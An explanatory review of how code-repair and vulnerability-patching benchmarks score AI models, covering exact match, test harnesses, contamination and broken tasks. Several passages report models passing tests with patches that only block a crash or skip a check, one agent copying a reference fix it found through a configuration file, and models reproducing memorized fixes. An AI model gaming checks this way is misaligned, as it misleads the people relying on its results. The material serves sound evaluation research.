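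| Benchmark | Model | Exact match | AST match | Judged equivalent | Missed by exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects4J (488 bugs) | RepairLLaMA | 124 | 125 | 144 | 14% |
| | CodeLlama-7B | 52 | 70 | 83 | 37% |
| | GPT-4 | 47 | 60 | 72 | 35% |
| HumanEval-Java (162 bugs) | RepairLLaMA | 75 | 82 | 109 | 31% |
| | CodeLlama-7B | 71 | 81 | 103 | 31% |
| | GPT-4 | 64 | 74 | 116 | 45% |
| GitBug-Java (90 bugs) | RepairLLaMA | 15 | 16 | 20 | 25% |
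| | CodeLlama-7B | 8 | 9 | 12 | 33% |
| | GPT-4 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 40% |

On Defects4J, the extra training reduced the share of CodeLlama's correct patches that exact match rejected from 37% to 14%, most likely because the model learned to write fixes the way open-source developers do. The training did not change the share on HumanEval-Java, whose short exercises look little like code from open-source projects.

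AST match recovered 13 of the 25 Defects4J bugs that exact match had missed for GPT-4, but only 10 of 52 on HumanEval-Java. About half of GPT-4's losses on Defects4J therefore came from layout, while most of those on HumanEval-Java came from differences in the code itself. These figures count bugs rather than patches, so a model can get credit for a bug even when exact match rejects several of its correct patches.

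*ComBench* has results for models from 2025, with one candidate per build failure. GPT-5 produced 82 patches that reviewers judged semantically correct and 40 that counted as exact matches, out of 200. The benchmark's containment rule therefore missed at least 42 of the 82 correct patches, or 51%. It missed more if any of the 40 matches were incorrect, which is possible because the rule can accept an incomplete patch. A strict equality test would miss at least as many correct patches as the containment rule, since any patch that passes the equality test also passes the containment rule.

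By the same calculation, exact match rejects at least 25 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 73 correct patches (34%) and at least 32 of the 84 correct patches from Claude Sonnet 4 working as an agent (38%).

### Bounds when many patches have no label

All these percentages depend on somebody having found the correct patches that don't match, and often nobody has looked for them. Nafis counted the labels in the Defects4J data that Silva and colleagues released, which contains 55,466 distinct candidates from 14 model configurations. Of these, 1,544 are labelled correct, 1,305 because they match the developer's fix and 239 because reviewers accepted them. Another 51,751 are labelled incorrect, mostly because they were recorded as failing to compile or failing a test. The remaining 2,171 have no label.

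Let *u* be the number of unlabelled patches that are in fact correct. Matching then finds this share of all the correct patches:

$$\frac{1305}{1305+239+u},\qquad 0\le u\le 2171$$

If none of the unlabelled patches is correct, exact matching finds 1,305 of 1,544 correct patches, or 85%. If all of them are correct, it finds 1,305 of 3,715, or 35%. The range is wide even though only 3.9% of the candidates lack a label, because correct patches are rare and the unlabelled patches outnumber the known correct ones.

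Reviewers accepted 239 patches and rejected 1,302, an acceptance rate of 15.5%. If the unlabelled patches were correct at that rate, about 337 of them would be correct, and matching would find about 69% of all the correct patches. This is a guess, because the unlabelled patches may not resemble the reviewed ones.

The bounds also depend on the existing labels being correct. Nafis found that some recorded failures were test harness errors, so some candidates labelled incorrect are correct, and the true share could be lower than the formula gives. Because Silva and colleagues sent a patch to reviewers only if it matched neither as text nor as a syntax tree, the 1,305 matches presumably include tree matches that plain string matching would miss.

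### SeCuRepair's human study

Yang and colleagues appear to report the widest gap between exact match and human judgement, but their figures are easy to misread. After they changed how they split the data between training and testing, every model they tested scored below 5% on exact match. These scores were too low to distinguish the models, so Yang and colleagues dropped exact match from their main results.

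Four people with at least two years' experience in software security and C or C++ then rated patches for 309 vulnerable functions. The patches came from SeCuRepair, GPT-4o (a general model from 2024) and VulMaster (an earlier model for repairing vulnerabilities). The raters saw the patches for each function in random order, alongside the developer's fix, and scored each patch from 1 (not similar at all to the developer's fix) to 5 (exactly the same in meaning).

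| System | Scored 1 | Scored 2 | Scored 3 | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeCuRepair | 9 | 121 | 124 | 24 | 31 | 2.83 |
| GPT-4o | 28 | 127 | 104 | 31 | 19 | 2.63 |
| VulMaster | 83 | 164 | 47 | 12 | 3 | 1.99 |

Yang and colleagues count any score of 3 or more as a "workable" draft, which gives SeCuRepair 58%, GPT-4o 50% and VulMaster 20%. A score of 3 means that the patch contains key parts of the developer's logic but is incomplete or has extra logic that doesn't belong. Some of these patches fixed only part of the problem, some included faulty restructuring of the code, and some added so many null checks that they might change the intended behaviour. Exact match is right to reject a patch that leaves part of a vulnerability open, so the gap between SeCuRepair's 58% and its exact-match score of below 5% doesn't show that more than half of its patches were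 wrongly rejected.

More than two-thirds of SeCuRepair's workable drafts scored 3. Only 31 of its 309 patches (10%) scored 5, compared with 19 (6%) for GPT-4o and 3 (1%) for VulMaster. The patches that scored 4 are harder to classify. Many did the same job in a wordier or less readable way, so they would be false negatives if exact match rejected them, but others called different library functions whose behaviour may differ slightly.

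Even the patches that scored 5 don't give a false-negative rate, because some of them may have been exact matches. The published figure of "below 5%" describes the models' overall results and doesn't show which of the 309 patches matched. The raters were also judging similarity to the developer's fix, which Yang and colleagues used as a stand-in for correctness because checking each patch properly would have taken too long. A patch that removed the vulnerability in a completely different way could therefore have failed exact match and also received a low score from the raters. Calculating a false-negative rate would require both a verdict on whether each of the 309 patches was correct and its exact-match result.

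## Matches that do not show a correct fix or a capable model

A patch can be scored as an exact match and still be wrong, either because the developer's fix was wrong or because the scorer compared too little of the patch. A matching patch may also be correct only because the model reproduced a fix from its training data, which is poor evidence that it could repair a bug that wasn't in that data.

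### When the developer's fix is wrong

A patch that exactly matches the reference fix also repeats any mistakes in it. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026), a study of vulnerabilities that needed several patches, gives two examples of faulty fixes. The first patch for CVE-2012-0038 left part of the vulnerability in place, and the complete fix came 18 days later. The patch for CVE-2018-7191 introduced a new defect because the developer assumed that `dev_get_valid_name()` returns 0 on success and any other value on failure, when any value of 0 or above means success.

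If a benchmark used that patch as its reference, exact-match scoring would mark a model correct for repeating the developer's mistake (a false positive) and mark a model that handled the return value properly as wrong (a false negative).

Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens in the standard repair benchmarks. The nearest figures answer other questions:

- *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025) describes 26 failed security fixes in the Linux kernel. Eleven left some of the original defects in place, and 15 repaired them wrongly or added new ones. The study collected failures only, so it gives no rate.
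- *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), a blog post, passes on an estimate by the software writer Capers Jones that about 7% of repairs add a new defect, and over 20% in very complex, badly structured programs. The estimate is old and covers repairs in general.
- *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025) compared before-and-after pairs across seven vulnerability datasets. In 973 pairs, about 1% of those left after earlier cleaning, the "vulnerable" code was identical to the "fixed" code of another pair. Some of these may be incomplete fixes that a developer later had to repair again, but a function can also have two unrelated vulnerabilities, and some labels may simply be wrong.

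Running the reference fix catches some errors in it. The developers' fixes in Defects4J pass their projects' tests, and *ComBench* kept only build failures that the developer's fix resolved when the researchers reran the build. But a fix that passes its tests can still be wrong. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues studied 998 buggy programs by students on an introductory course, each with two independent test suites. They found that students' own fixes could overfit, passing the tests the students had used for feedback but failing others. Professional developers presumably do better, but Big-Vul has no tests to check their fixes.

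### Commits that mix or split changes

Sometimes the developer fixed the bug properly but the benchmark recorded the fix badly. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2020), in *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits*, call a commit *tangled* when it serves several purposes, such as fixing a bug and tidying the code around it. They had volunteers label bug-fixing commits line by line to find out which changes belonged to the fix.

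Tangling mostly causes false negatives, because a model is unlikely to make changes unrelated to the fix. It causes false positives when a dataset splits a commit into separate functions. For example, a commit might fix a buffer overflow in one function and rename a variable in another. If the dataset treats every changed function as vulnerable, it will record the renaming as a security fix, and exact match will credit a model that reproduces the renaming with repairing a vulnerability that did not exist.

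Yadav and Wilson (2025), in *R+R*, found samples like this in the dataset used to train and test VulRepair, which merges Big-Vul with a similar collection called CVEfixes. They checked by hand 68 test functions from the most dangerous categories of vulnerability. Only 30 had the right category label, 38 contained all the code needed to confirm the vulnerability and its repair, and 21 met both conditions.

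The other 47 reference fixes may still be correct, since a developer's fix can be good even when its label is wrong. The 30 incomplete samples are the bigger problem for exact match, because matching one of them exactly can't show that the vulnerability is gone.

Some recorded fixes change nothing except, at most, whitespace. *Mitigating fix reversal* (2026) skipped 250 Big-Vul pairs because the code before and after was identical once whitespace was compressed. A scorer that ignores whitespace would mark a model correct for leaving such code unchanged. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* reports that 94.36% of Big-Vul's pairs are identical before and after, but most of these are probably functions that the commit never changed. *LLMs in Code Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) reports that a similar share of Big-Vul's functions, 95.5%, are labelled non-vulnerable.

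*JavaVulBench* (2026), a newer Java collection, filters out commits that only change tests, formatting or code structure.

Splitting a commit also causes trouble when every part of it is necessary. In this invented C example, the developer stops a function from writing past the end of a buffer by telling it how large the buffer is:

```diff
  // parser.c
- int read_name(char *out) {
+ int read_name(char *out, size_t size) {

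  // main.c
- read_name(name);
+ read_name(name, sizeof name);
```

On a function-level dataset, a model that matches only the first function scores 50%, and its program doesn't compile.

Vulnerability fixes often change more than one function. *Two Views, One Fix* (Frontzkowski, Iannone and Scandariato, 2026) examined 81 C and C++ vulnerabilities from Vul4C, a benchmark with working exploits. The developers' fixes for 23 of them (28%) changed more than one function, even though each vulnerability was confined to a single file. Across five repair models, with 50 candidates per vulnerability, only one of those 23 received a patch that stopped the exploit and passed the available tests. The vulnerability datasets Big-Vul, CVEfixes and PrimeVul store each changed function as a separate sample and don't record which functions changed together.

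### When the comparison leaves something out

Normalisation can turn a wrong patch into a match, as in this Python example:

```python
# reference fix
for item in cart:
    total += item.price
total += shipping

# candidate
for item in cart:
    total += item.price
    total += shipping
```

If a scorer deletes all whitespace, a candidate patch can match the reference even though its indented last line wrongly charges for shipping once per item. Replacing literal values with labels is just as dangerous because time limits of 30 seconds and 3,000 seconds can both become `INT_1`.

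The position of a change matters too. OpenAI's 2026 article on SWE-bench Verified contains a real example, a bug in the login code of Django, a Python web framework. Django lets a website identify its users by something other than a username, such as an email address. The developer added two lines that stop the login if the username or password is missing. When OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.2 remembered this fix, the model wrote the same two lines in a different place:

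```python
# developer's fix
if username is None:
    username = kwargs.get(UserModel.USERNAME_FIELD)
if username is None or password is None:   # added
    return                                 # added

# GPT-5.2's version
if username is None or password is None:   # added
    return                                 # added
if username is None:
    username = kwargs.get(UserModel.USERNAME_FIELD)
```

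GPT-5.2's version checks whether `username` is empty before Django has looked for the email address. If a program passes the address under the name `email`, `username` is still empty, and Django rejects a valid login. OpenAI calls this output "the exact gold patch", but only the added lines match. A scorer that compared only those lines would accept the output, but one that compared the whole function would reject it.

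*ComBench*'s containment rule can count an incomplete fix as a match. If a developer added a missing bounds check in two places, a candidate with only the first check would compile and match, but an attacker could still exploit the second place.

### Duplicates in the training data

A matching patch can also be correct but be weak evidence of the model's ability, because the model may have remembered the fix. That possibility matters a great deal when predicting how the model will do on new bugs, though not to someone who only needs the patch.

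The clearest case is VulRepair, whose developers reported in 2022 that it matched 44% of reference fixes. It was trained and tested on merged data from Big-Vul and CVEfixes, which draw on many of the same public records. *Multi-LLM Collaboration + Data-Centric Innovation = 2x Better Vulnerability Repair* (2024), which introduced VulMaster, found that about 60% of the function-and-fix pairs were duplicates. Because the merged data had been split at random, many test functions were also in the training set, along with their fixes. When the VulMaster researchers removed the duplicates and retrained VulRepair, its exact-match score fell from 44.2% to 10.2%.

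Yadav and Wilson repeated the experiment with six training runs per setting and averaged the results:

| Version of the dataset | Training functions | Test functions | VulRepair's exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6,776 | 1,706 | 40.4% |
| Shared functions removed from the training set | 4,387 | 1,615 | 8.9% |
| Shared functions removed from the test set | 5,183 | 819 | 13.2% |
| As above, also treating identical code with different labels as duplicates | 4,918 | 672 | 10.3% |

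The original score corresponds to about 690 matches. Removing the shared functions from the test set left 819, and 13.2% of those is about 108 matches. If the original model also scored 13.2% on those 819, roughly 580 of its 690 matches were on functions that appeared more than once in the data.

The last row shows why searching for identical entries isn't enough. Each entry began with a label for the type of vulnerability, and the two source datasets sometimes gave the same function different labels, so the search would treat these as different entries.

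With the shared functions removed from the training set, the six runs' scores ranged from 6.6% to 10.5%, so small differences between them mean little.

Duplicates can also come from an earlier stage of training. VQM, a later repair model, was trained first on general bug fixes and then on vulnerability fixes. Yadav and Wilson found 511 of its 1,090 test functions (47%) in the general bug-fix set. Duplicates remain a problem in recent work. *LLMs in Code Vulnerability Analysis*, published in January 2026, describes its VulRepair data as 8,482 pairs, the size of the dataset before anyone removed duplicates.

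### Scores on unseen projects

Removing duplicates still leaves functions from the same project in both the training and test sets. To test how much this matters, Yang and colleagues trained three models (VulMaster, FAVOR and CodeT5) on Big-Vul twice, once with functions assigned to the two sets at random and once with each project confined to a single set. They also left out a part of VulMaster that had been trained on bug fixes from some of the test projects.

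When no project appeared in both the training and test sets, exact-match scores fell by 88–90%. CodeBLEU, a similarity score that gives partial credit, fell by 21–30%. These are relative falls, so a model that matched 20% of fixes on the random split would match about 2% on the stricter one.

This is strong evidence that an exact-match score from a random split is almost useless for predicting how often a model will match fixes in a new project. Yang and colleagues also conclude that the models mainly overfit to the surface features of particular projects. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out several other explanations.

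Duplicates could explain some of the difference in scores between the two splits. Yang and colleagues don't describe removing them from the random split, and the VulRepair results show that duplicates alone can account for a fall of more than three-quarters. Knowledge of a project's conventions could also contribute. A model that has seen other functions from a project can learn the names of its error codes and helper functions. Without that knowledge, it may write a correct check and still miss the match because it returns `-1` where the developer returned `ERR_RANGE`. Knowing the conventions is a real skill, and a company would expect a tool that works inside its own code to have it. The two splits also have different test functions, and one set may be harder.

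The smaller fall in CodeBLEU fits all of these explanations. Nobody ran the patches, so the experiment doesn't show how many correct repairs the models lost. A cleaner test would remove duplicates first, keep the same test functions in both conditions, and check whether the patches work.

A smaller experiment by Yang and colleagues tests the role of memory more directly. They took 10 bugs that the models had repaired correctly after training on a random split, and gave the local variables new but sensible names. The bugs were otherwise unchanged, yet the models failed on 40% to 70% of them. For example, VulMaster had correctly added a check that a length was not negative, but after `plenbytes` was renamed `nbytes`, it added an irrelevant function call instead. The sample is tiny and one researcher judged the results, but differences between projects can't explain these failures.

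Splitting the data by date is another option, but it can also change the mix of vulnerabilities. Frontzkowski and colleagues trained a model called GraphT5 that matched 23.1% of fixes on a set combining Big-Vul and CVEfixes but only 5.4% on PrimeVul, where the test fixes are newer than the training fixes. Out-of-bounds writes also rose from less than 7% of PrimeVul's training data to more than 16% of its test data.

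PrimeVul's test set doesn't seem harder in general, though. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no extra training on any of these datasets, did slightly better on PrimeVul (7.9% and 9.1%) than on the combined set (5.3% and 8.0%). This suggests that GraphT5 lost an advantage from its training data, although the general models may also have seen some of the fixes in their own training.

### What OpenAI's models and others remembered

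Developers train large language models on huge collections of public text and code, so no choice of data split can guarantee that a public fix is absent from the training data. In February 2026, OpenAI published evidence that leading models of the time had solutions from SWE-bench Verified in their training data.

OpenAI's researchers first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that they considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 named the parameter and wrote that it had probably been added around version 4.1.

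OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 was given the issue, the reference fix and the tests. It had up to 15 turns to vary its prompts and draw out the model's knowledge. A second model rated how much each response revealed. For the strongest cases, another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't given away too much of the solution, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

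The three published examples are not equally convincing.

Gemini 3 Flash provides the best example of a match that does not show a capable model. Its prompt contained a task number and a request for the task's text and patch, but no description of the bug. The model still described the problem (usernames could end in a line break) and reproduced the fix, including the file, the line numbers and both changed lines.

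GPT-5.2 received a task number and part of the issue's title. It named the right file, class and method, and wrote the two lines of the login check, though in the wrong place. The title showed that the code shouldn't query the database when the username is `None`, so half of the condition was easy to guess, but the password check is harder to explain that way.

Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a comment and four lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library. The developer's fix was to delete those lines, so they were in Astropy's public code before the fix existed. The quotation proves that the model had seen Astropy's source code. It is weaker evidence that the model had seen the fix, because the prompt described the behaviour that the developer removed.

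OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks each model remembered, so these examples can't be used to correct a score. They also come from deliberate questioning, and a model that can recall a fix when questioned may not use it when solving the task normally. But OpenAI reports that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen. On SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark it recommended instead, the same method found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete reference fix word for word.

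### Why long matches are more suspicious

A match is evidence of contamination only if the model would have been unlikely to produce it otherwise. The strength of the evidence is a ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{match}\mid\text{the model saw the fix})}{P(\text{match}\mid\text{the model did not see the fix})}$$

The fix for the array bug changes `>=` to `>`. A competent model that has never seen the fix might still write it 80% of the time. Even if a model that had seen the fix always matched it, a match would be only 1.25 times as likely from that model, so it would be almost no evidence that a model had seen the fix.

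Suppose a fix has 40 new tokens, and a model that hasn't seen it has an 80% chance of choosing each one as the developer did. Its chance of matching all 40 is 0.8 to the power of 40, or about 1 in 7,500. If a model that had seen the fix would reproduce it half the time, it would be over 3,700 times as likely to produce a match. The real numbers will differ, because tokens aren't independent and some are much easier to guess than others, but the gap between the two cases is very large.

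A longer match is usually stronger evidence of memorization because a longer patch tends to involve more arbitrary choices. But a short, unusual phrase can be stronger evidence than forty tokens of standard code that every programmer writes the same way. In the TensorFlow fix for CVE-2021-29513, any competent model might write the null check, but reproducing the developer's error message, "Unexpected numpy data type", would be more suspicious.

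Whether a match is evidence of memorization also depends on the prompt. In the Gemini example, the fix replaced `$` with `\Z` in two places, a change that a programmer who knew about the bug might easily make. The match suggests memorization because the prompt gave the model only a task number.

Tangled commits, which combine separate changes, can help reveal contamination. One SWE-bench Verified task comes from a change to the mathematics library SymPy that fixed three separate issues, but the task describes only one. If a model reproduced the developer's code for all three, the match would be hard to explain unless the model had seen that code in training.

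Most exact matches are not this revealing, because models mainly match small fixes. In the study by Frontzkowski and colleagues, 57% of GraphT5's matches and 70% of GPT-4o's were on fixes with a single block of changed lines. Outsiders also usually can't check the training data. Frontzkowski and colleagues found some of their test commits in the public collection from which CodeT5's developers drew part of its training data, but the exact selection isn't available. For GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, they had only the training cutoff dates, October 2023 and January 2025, and many of the fixes in their test sets predate those cutoffs.

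## Scoring by running tests, and where tests and exact match disagree

A test checks what a patched program does, so it doesn't matter whether the patch uses `!p` or `p == nullptr`. Running tests therefore avoids most of the errors that come from comparing text. But tests can miss bugs, some check for behavior the task doesn't require, and the software that runs them can record the wrong result.

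### How a test harness scores a patch

For each bug, the test harness goes through these steps:

1. It restores the project as it was just before the developer's fix, with the compiler and libraries that the project needs.
2. It applies the candidate patch.
3. It builds the program, if the language requires that, and rejects the patch if the build fails.
4. It runs the tests that expose the bug.
5. It runs the regression tests, which check that nothing else has broken.
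6. It reads the results from the log and accepts the patch only if every test passed.

For the array bug, an exposing test could try to read position 3 of a three-item array, which only has positions 0 to 2. A regression test could read position 0. Together, these tests reject the unchanged line (candidate F) and accept all four correct candidates, including C and D, which string, token and AST match all reject. They also accept candidate E, which is wrong, because neither test reads the last item.

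A failure counts against a patch only if the test is sound and the harness ran it properly. Nafis re-ran Defects4J candidates, each alongside the developer's fixed version and the buggy version, and then repeated the whole set in reverse order. A test counted only if the fixed version passed it both times and the buggy version failed it both times in the same way. Nafis marked a candidate wrong if it failed such a test twice in the same way, and unknown if it passed.

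### What a match and a test result can each prove

Nafis doesn't label passing candidates as correct because a failed test shows that a patch is wrong, but a patch can pass every test and still be wrong. Exact match can confirm that a patch is correct, but a patch that differs from the reference may also be correct.

The two methods can therefore set limits on the number of correct patches. Suppose that every reference fix is correct and that the tests never reject a correct patch. Then every match is correct and every correct patch passes:

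$$\text{matches}\;\le\;\text{correct patches}\;\le\;\text{passes}$$

RepairLLaMA's counts on Defects4J (124, 144 and 195 bugs) fit this pattern. If the candidates stay the same, adding tests can lower the number of passes but can't raise it. A leaderboard that counts every passing patch as a success, as SWE-bench's does, reports the upper limit.

Combining the two verdicts gives four cases:

| | Passes every test | Fails a test |
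|---|---|---|
| **Matches the reference** | Correct, unless the developer's fix is wrong. The model may have remembered the fix. | The harness is probably at fault, or the comparison left out part of the patch. |
| **Does not match** | Unknown. It may be a different correct repair or an overfitting patch, which is wrong on behaviour that the tests don't check. | Probably wrong, unless the test demands something that the task didn't. |

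In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) found that only 15 (11%) of 133 passing patches for SWE-bench Verified were identical to the developer's fix, ignoring comments. Exact match would confirm those 15 as correct but would not show whether the other 118 were.

### Wrong patches that pass

Researchers knew about this problem long before language models wrote patches. In 2015, Qi, Long, Achour and Rinard re-examined patches from early repair tools, which searched through variants of a program until one passed its tests. Most of the passing patches were equivalent to deleting a feature. If a test fails because a feature crashes, and no other test uses that feature, removing it makes the whole suite pass. Some of the test harnesses were also faulty. Wu and colleagues recount that some checked only a weak proxy for the program's output, and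 that tests of patches to the PHP interpreter used the patched interpreter to help check the results.

Wang, Pradel and Liu studied a more recent set, 877 passing patches that three tools (CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands) produced for SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developer changed as part of the fix. When the researchers ran all of each project's test files, 68 of the 877 patches (7.8%) failed a test that the reference fix passed. They excluded unreliable tests and those that only checked coding conventions, such as spaces at the end of a line. In one Django task, CodeStory's patch changed how the program encodes session data, apparently in a way that the existing decoder couldn't read. The test for the decoder was in a file that SWE-bench doesn't run for that task.

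To look for errors that the project's own tests miss, the researchers built PatchDiff, which gives a language model the candidate patch and the reference fix and asks for a test that passes on one and fails on the other. PatchDiff found such a test for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%), and 215 of those had passed all of the project's tests.

A patch can behave differently from the reference without being wrong, so the researchers examined 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

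One of the incorrect patches was for the mathematics library SymPy. With a setting called `evaluate` turned off, SymPy raised an error when users created ordinary points, wrongly reporting that the points had imaginary coordinates. The developer corrected the check for imaginary coordinates. CodeStory's patch skipped the check whenever `evaluate` was off, which stopped the false error but also let users create points that did have imaginary coordinates.

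The undecided patches mostly differed from the reference in ways that the issue didn't cover. For example, in Matplotlib, a plotting library, saving a figure in Python's pickle format caused an error because the figure's `canvas` attribute couldn't be saved. CodeStory's patch left `canvas` empty after the figure was reloaded, while the developer's version kept it available. Both patches fix the error, which was all the issue required.

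From this sample, Wang, Pradel and Liu estimate that about 11% of passing patches are incorrect. They apply the rate of 22 in 77 to all 260 patches, then add 23 that failed the wider tests but that PatchDiff didn't flag. This treats the 51 undecided patches as acceptable. If all of them were wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%. Either figure could be too low, because PatchDiff flags a patch only if it generates a test that exposes the difference.

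*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found 345 incorrect patches that SWE-bench had recorded as passing, 169 in the Verified set and 176 in a smaller set called Lite. The two sets share some tasks, so the total may count some patches twice.

Some of these patches passed because the tests missed a case. One task was to make a curve-fitting function in Seaborn, another plotting library, handle missing data. A candidate patch removed the missing values from the `x` and `y` columns separately, and raised an error if the columns then had different lengths. The original test used data with the same number of values missing from each column, so the lengths still matched afterwards. If values are missing only from `x`, the lengths differ and the patch raises the error instead of fitting the curve.

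Other patches passed because the harness misread the log. SWE-bench uses a short parser for each project to find the name and result of every test in the log. Django sometimes prints these on separate lines, and in one case the parser mistook the comment "Regression for #9362" for a test name. Yu and colleagues found errors in the recorded test lists of 271 of the 500 Verified tasks. After they corrected the parser and the lists, 79 patches in the Verified set changed from passing to failing.

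The largest count comes from *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which re-tested 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked systems on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 wrote tests for code near the developer's change that the existing tests didn't reach. It also wrote deliberately faulty versions of the reference fix and added a test to catch each one that passed. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 patches (19.8%), and the top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

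UTBoost's added tests rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, so the number of wrong patches found depends heavily on how hard someone looks. It also depends on what the new tests treat as required. The main example in *SWE-ABS* is a Django task about passing a database password to another program through an environment variable:

```python
env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)   # reference fix
env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd        # 25 candidates
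```

An environment variable must be text, so the 25 candidates fail if the password is a number. The strengthened suite tests for that and rejects them. The reference fix handles numeric passwords, but *SWE-ABS*'s summary of the task doesn't mention them. A reviewer who expected passwords to be text could reasonably accept the candidates.

The researchers knew that tests written by someone who could see the reference fix might require its incidental details. They inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks, found this problem in 53, and revised or removed the checks responsible. They call this a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but Wu and colleagues point out that the figure is a share of tasks, not the share of correct patches that the tests rejected. Excluding those 53 tasks reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2%. The researchers also examined 100 rejected patches and attributed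 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, but their published categories do not include one for patches that were actually correct.

Tests catch fewer wrong patches when the repair system can use them while it works. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment on 449 tasks in which models received automatically written tests for each issue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, first produced 229 patches that passed these visible tests, but 50 of them failed the benchmark's hidden tests. After it revised its patches using the test results, 251 passed the visible tests, but 64 of them failed the hidden ones. The revisions therefore added a net 22 patches that passed the visible tests, but only 8 that passed both sets.

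### Security patches that only stop the crash

The main test in many security benchmarks runs a *proof of concept* (an input that triggers the vulnerability) and checks whether the program still crashes. A patch can pass this test by blocking only that input, without fixing the flaw.

Models now do very well on this kind of test. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, run as an agent with a $5 budget per task, passed 97.3% of the tasks in SEC-bench, a set of 300 vulnerabilities in C and C++. *PatchBench* warns that the model may have memorized some of the developers' fixes, and that a patch can suppress one crash without being a robust repair.

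Stricter tests give a much lower score. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026), a study from Northwestern University, used 112 security bugs from 84 open-source projects and collected the tests that maintainers had added with each real fix. Pogorelec's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) reports that the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.7, stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the maintainers' tests only about 61% of the time, so about a third of its crash-stopping patches failed those tests.

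Two patches for a PHP bug both passed PHP's existing tests. One corrected the faulty logic, as the maintainers had. The other raised an error whenever the inputs looked unusual, which stopped the crash but also broke calls that PHP is supposed to handle. Only the test that the maintainers had written for the fix distinguished the two patches.

The same study includes a case where both exact match and tests would have been misleading. In an early version of the setup, an agent read a configuration file that pointed to the reference fix, and its edits then matched that fix exactly. The patch was presumably correct, but it was no evidence that the agent could repair the bug by itself.

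1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 6,080 patches that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 generated for six recent vulnerabilities. The vulnerabilities were chosen because their fixes touched several files, functions or code paths.

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability and changed nothing else that mattered | 26.0% |
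| Fixed the vulnerability but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the vulnerability in place, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

More than a third of the patches in the first two groups were still fragile because they blocked the known route to the dangerous code without making that code safe. One of the vulnerabilities was in Spring AI, a Java library that passed users' text to a component that could run it as code. Both models often disabled certain characters in the text, which can stop the known attack but may not stop one written differently. A proper fix would replace the component with a restricted version.

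These percentages don't describe vulnerability repair in general. Some of the prompts deliberately contained wrong information about the cause or the fix, and the share of clean fixes ranged from 15% with wrong information to 31% with carefully checked information. The grades also came mostly from the two models that wrote the patches. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet averaged the grade each model gave its own patch with the grade the other model gave it.

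### Correct patches that tests reject

Developers write tests to check their own fix, and such tests can depend on details that another correct fix wouldn't share. OpenAI measured how often this happened in SWE-bench Verified as part of the audit it published in February 2026. It selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six software engineers review each one. They found serious faults in the tests or the task descriptions of 59.4% of the 138:

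- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and required a particular implementation.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features that the description didn't mention.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

A task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, is an example of narrow testing. The task was to make one of Pylint's programs read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developer's fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name. A patch that reads type hints perfectly but has no function of that name fails before any test in the importing file can run. Such tests have the same weakness as exact match, because a correct patch can fail for using a different name.

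The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks that o3 found difficult. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500, and the 362 tasks outside the audit could contain more. The audit is also a poor guide to wrong patches that pass, because if a task's tests were so weak that almost anything passed, o3 would have solved it consistently and the engineers would never have seen it.

OpenAI later withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, based on the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of all 731). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task,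 and by their labels 249 were broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so any broken tasks among those would add to the total.

"Broken" covers both tests that demanded details the task didn't specify and tests that checked so little that incomplete patches could pass. The engineers chose weak tests as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

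Models have nevertheless reached a pass rate of 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, or about 587 tasks. If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks are not known to be broken, so at least 105 of the passes must have come from broken ones. Weak tests were the main problem in only about 69 tasks, so they can't account for all 105. In the remaining cases, a model must have satisfied tests that were too strict or didn't fit the description, perhaps by guessing the project's conventions or remembering the fix.

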